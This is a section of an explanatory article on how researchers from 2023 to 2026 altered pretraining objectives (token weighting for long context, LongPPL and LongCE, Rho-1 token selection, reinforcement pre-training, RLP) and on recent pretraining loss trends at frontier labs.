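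Long windows also help models learn from examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro's near-perfect average on that part of ATLAS suggests that this works even with very long sets of examples. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* extends the idea to learning on the job. Models currently retain little from one conversation to the next, but a long enough window could hold a record of their past work, including their mistakes. Epoch AI considers today's windows too short for much of this but notes that they have been growing about 30-fold a year. A model learning this way would sometimes need to recall one mistake among months of similar events. That is closer to the task of finding eight related items, where Gemini's average fell to about 50.

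## Changing what pretraining rewards, 2023 to 2026

Models may use long inputs poorly partly because pretraining rewards them so little for doing better. In the earlier calculation, a model that recovered every distant word would lower its average loss by only about 0.02 nats. An obvious remedy is to change the weights $w_i$, which the GPT formula sets to 1 for every predicted token. Since 2023, researchers have tried several ways of doing this, and some have also rewarded models for reasoning about a token before predicting it.

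### Weighting tokens that depend on distant text

To give these tokens more weight, a program first has to find them in text where nobody has marked them. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, had a model predict each token twice, once from the full context and once from only the most recent part. They call the gain the long-short difference:

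$$\text{LSD}(x_i) = \log P(x_i \mid \text{long context}) - \log P(x_i \mid \text{short context})$$

The short context was 4,096 tokens, in documents of up to 32,000. A token counts as a key token if its log probability is more than 2 higher with the long context than with the short one, which makes it at least 7.4 times as probable. Its log probability with the long context must also be above −2, a probability of about 0.14, which excludes words that are hard to predict with any amount of context.

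LongPPL, Fang and colleagues' new measure, is the perplexity of the key tokens alone. For training, they designed a loss called LongCE, which keeps every token but multiplies its loss by a weight:

$$w_i = \min\left(\frac{P(x_i \mid \text{long context})}{P(x_i \mid \text{short context})},\ 5\right)$$

The table applies both to made-up probabilities for page 40 of the lighthouse novel.

| Next token | Probability, short context | Probability, long context | LSD | In LongPPL? | Weight in LongCE |
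|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marguerite | 0.01 | 0.6 | 4.09 | yes | 5 |
| comma | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | no | 1 |
| a rare word | 0.001 | 0.01 | 2.30 | no | 5 |
| the | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.69 | no | 0.5 |

LongCE, which has no second condition, gives the rare word the maximum weight. If all the distant words in the earlier calculation had a weight of 5, recovering them would lower the loss by 0.1 nats instead of 0.02.

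Fang and colleagues calculated LongPPL, a form of perplexity, for a range of models on 50 government reports and compared the results with the models' scores on three long-context tests. Lower perplexity correlated strongly with higher scores.

| Test | Correlation with ordinary perplexity | Correlation with LongPPL |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench | −0.11 | −0.96 |
| LongEval | 0.31 | −0.86 |
| RULER | 0.33 | −0.84 |

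Fewer than 10 percent of tokens in the reports had a difference above 2, so the other tokens mostly determined ordinary perplexity. Longer context helped a much larger share of tokens in Hu and colleagues' tests on novels, but most of those improvements may have been small.

LongPPL needs a capable second model to choose the key tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model was good enough, but when each model chose its own key tokens, LongPPL did not distinguish strong models from weak ones. It also has no advantage over ordinary perplexity on short texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) used both measures to compare ways of writing out short chains of reasoning, and ordinary perplexity tracked the results better (a rank correlation of 0.82, against about 0.6 for LongPPL).

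Fang and colleagues tested LongCE while extending Llama 2 7B to 32,000 tokens, rather than pretraining a model from scratch. After 200 steps on books, the model scored 46 on LongEval with LongCE and 24 with the ordinary loss. On RULER, it scored 49.7 and 42.7. LongCE also has to predict each token from a short context, which added about 80 percent to the computation. But 100 steps with LongCE took less computation than 200 ordinary steps and still gave 46 on LongEval and 48.3 on RULER. The gains varied a lot, though. With scientific papers instead of books, the gain on LongEval was only 2 points.

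*Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) reports smaller gains on a newer model, Llama 3 8B. It includes a real example similar to Marguerite, the character Melquíades in *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, who returns after 10,000 tokens without a mention. The loss on "Mel", the first token of his name, falls from 4.84 with 8,000 tokens of context to 3.76 with 32,000, so the method gives that token more weight.

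Llama 3 averaged 67.1 on long-context tests when all tokens had equal weight in training. Ignoring the lowest-scoring tokens and giving the others more weight raised the average to 68.5, but the model's score on short general-knowledge questions fell from 63.4 to 60.2. When a frozen copy of the original model scored the tokens, the long-context average was 67.7 and the general-knowledge score did not fall.

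Equal weights also have a theoretical advantage. Helm and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, a model trained with equal weights learns the true probabilities. Suppose instead that the next word is "Marguerite" half the time and "she" the other half, but the name always has a weight of 5 and the pronoun a weight of 1. The loss is then lowest when the model gives the name a probability of 5/6, or 83 percent, so the model would use distant names too often.

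### Marking good text and skipping tokens

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues tried to put human preferences into pretraining instead of adding them afterwards with RLHF. They scored segments of the training text automatically, for example with a classifier for offensive language, and compared five pretraining objectives. One gave higher-scoring segments more weight, which Helm and colleagues describe as a form of data selection.

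The best method in that comparison put a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of each segment and used the ordinary next-token loss on all of them. Developers then gave the trained model the "good" marker to generate text. This reduced undesirable text by up to a factor of ten, with little loss of ability, and worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by training on feedback. But the models were small, and programs scored the text, so the "preferences" were much simpler than those of InstructGPT's labelers.

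A year later, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, applied selection to single tokens. They first trained a reference model on a small, high-quality collection of text. For each token in a larger collection, they then calculated the excess loss:

$$\text{excess}(x_i) = \text{loss of the model in training} - \text{loss of the reference model}$$

If a token has a loss of 3 under the model being trained and 1 under the reference model, the excess is 2 and the token is probably worth learning. A typing error might have losses of 9 and 8.5, an excess of only 0.5, because neither model can predict it. Rho-1 trained on the 60 or 70 percent of tokens with the highest excess. The other tokens stayed in the context but had zero weight in the loss.

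Lin and colleagues found that much of ordinary training goes to tokens from which the model learns little. When they continued to train a small model on mathematical web pages, the loss fell notably for only 26 percent of tokens. It was low throughout for 51 percent, stayed high for 11 percent and rose for 12 percent.

On nine tests, mostly of mathematics, selection raised a 1.1-billion-parameter model's average score from 21.6 to 38.1 percent and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 55.8 to 66.2 percent. Some of this improvement must come from the reference data, which included text written by GPT models and material that people had selected. Without high-quality reference data, the average gain was at most 3.3 percent. All the experiments started from models that had already been through ordinary pretraining.

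Rho-1 does little to help a model use distant context. Its two models receive the same preceding text, at most 4,096 tokens, so a high excess loss shows that a token is learnable but not that it depends on much earlier text.

### Rewarding reasoning before each token

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) turned next-token prediction into a reinforcement learning task. The model writes out its reasoning, then predicts the next token. It receives a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts at each position, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The text supplies the correct answer, so training needs no labeler or reward model.

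Like the next-token loss, this reward does not distinguish a nearly correct output from a clearly wrong one. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) points out that ordinary text has many valid continuations, while a mathematics problem has a definite answer.

Dong and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 4,428 competition problems with solutions. They used a smaller model to filter out tokens that were easy to predict. On the hardest tokens of unseen solutions, the trained model was right 23.8 percent of the time, compared with 20.4 percent for the original model when it predicted directly. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 68.9 to 71.1.

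The training used a lot of compute per token. The 1,000 training steps covered about 256,000 token positions and required some 2 million attempts, each with its own chain of reasoning. By comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's pretraining covered 45 trillion tokens.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replaced the all-or-nothing reward with a graded one:

$$r = \log P(x_t \mid \text{context, reasoning}) - \log \bar{P}(x_t \mid \text{context})$$

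$\bar{P}$ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without reasoning. The formula has the same form as the long-short difference, except that the extra information is the model's own reasoning instead of distant text. If recalling that the keeper's name is Marguerite raises the name's probability from 0.1 to 0.6, the reward is 1.79. If a comma has a probability of 0.9 with or without the reasoning, the reward is 0. Training adjusts only the probabilities of the reasoning tokens and drops the ordinary loss.

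The table gives average scores for versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and science tests. The last column shows the scores after all versions received the same further training on worked solutions and checkable problems.

| Version | Before further training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| More ordinary pretraining | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |

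RLP's lead over ordinary pretraining shrank from 5.2 points to 2.6 after later training, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that the gains "compound" with it. In a 12-billion-parameter model, RLP's gain in average science score also fell with further training, from 22.8 points to 5.6. The usual later stages may therefore teach much of what RLP taught early.

RLP also required a lot of computation. With the same amount of computation, ordinary pretraining processed 35 times as much text, although RLP still did better. RLP rewarded only one randomly chosen token per document, and rewarding every token would take far more computation.

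*LoopRPT* (2026) adapted Dong and colleagues' idea to models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) tested the simpler option of leaving pretraining unchanged and starting ordinary reinforcement learning earlier. This helped on school mathematics problems after as few as 4 billion tokens of pretraining.

A different change, multi-token prediction, has reached large models. It trains a model to predict tokens further ahead as well as the next one. *Joint Training of Multi-Token Prediction in Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Coefficient Calibration* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3-Next and GLM-5 among the models that use it. The extra predictions help a model learn more from the same text, but they do not single out the tokens that depend on distant context.

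### The ordinary loss in 2026

The strongest argument for leaving the objective alone is that the ordinary loss is still falling and models are still getting better. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) contains a similar record for Anthropic. That record ends with a sharp drop for an unreleased model from November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The two companies use different data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

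Lower loss has come with new abilities. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI said a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further large advances at 0.68 to 0.70.

The cause of the acceleration is not settled. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied all the accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve partly reflects catching up and may not last. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI changed tokenizers after GPT-4, which can distort the older comparisons, and that the test data is small. Mowshowitz still doubts that the overall shape is an artefact.

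The record also cannot show that equal weights are best, because it measures every model with the same equally weighted loss and does not include how OpenAI weighted tokens in training. Developers can also change the weights without changing the formula. Helm and colleagues observe that leaving a document out of the training data is the same as giving its tokens a weight of zero. Such selection seems to matter a great deal. In small-scale experiments with public methods from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better models and training methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

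Pretraining loss explains only part of recent progress. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 have about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that open models at a fixed perplexity still improve about half as fast as the best open models do overall.

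Later training may still depend on a good base model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested this with chess, using models of up to a billion parameters. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the pretraining loss predicted final performance well. So the ordinary pretraining loss can be a useful guide to what a model will learn later, even though it does not reward that later learning.

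These figures don't show whether models have become better at using distant text. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI's loss falls by 0.02 nats in about seven weeks, so even a large improvement in recovering distant details would hardly show on the chart. OpenAI could make such an improvement visible by publishing the same loss for short and long contexts, or for key tokens alone.
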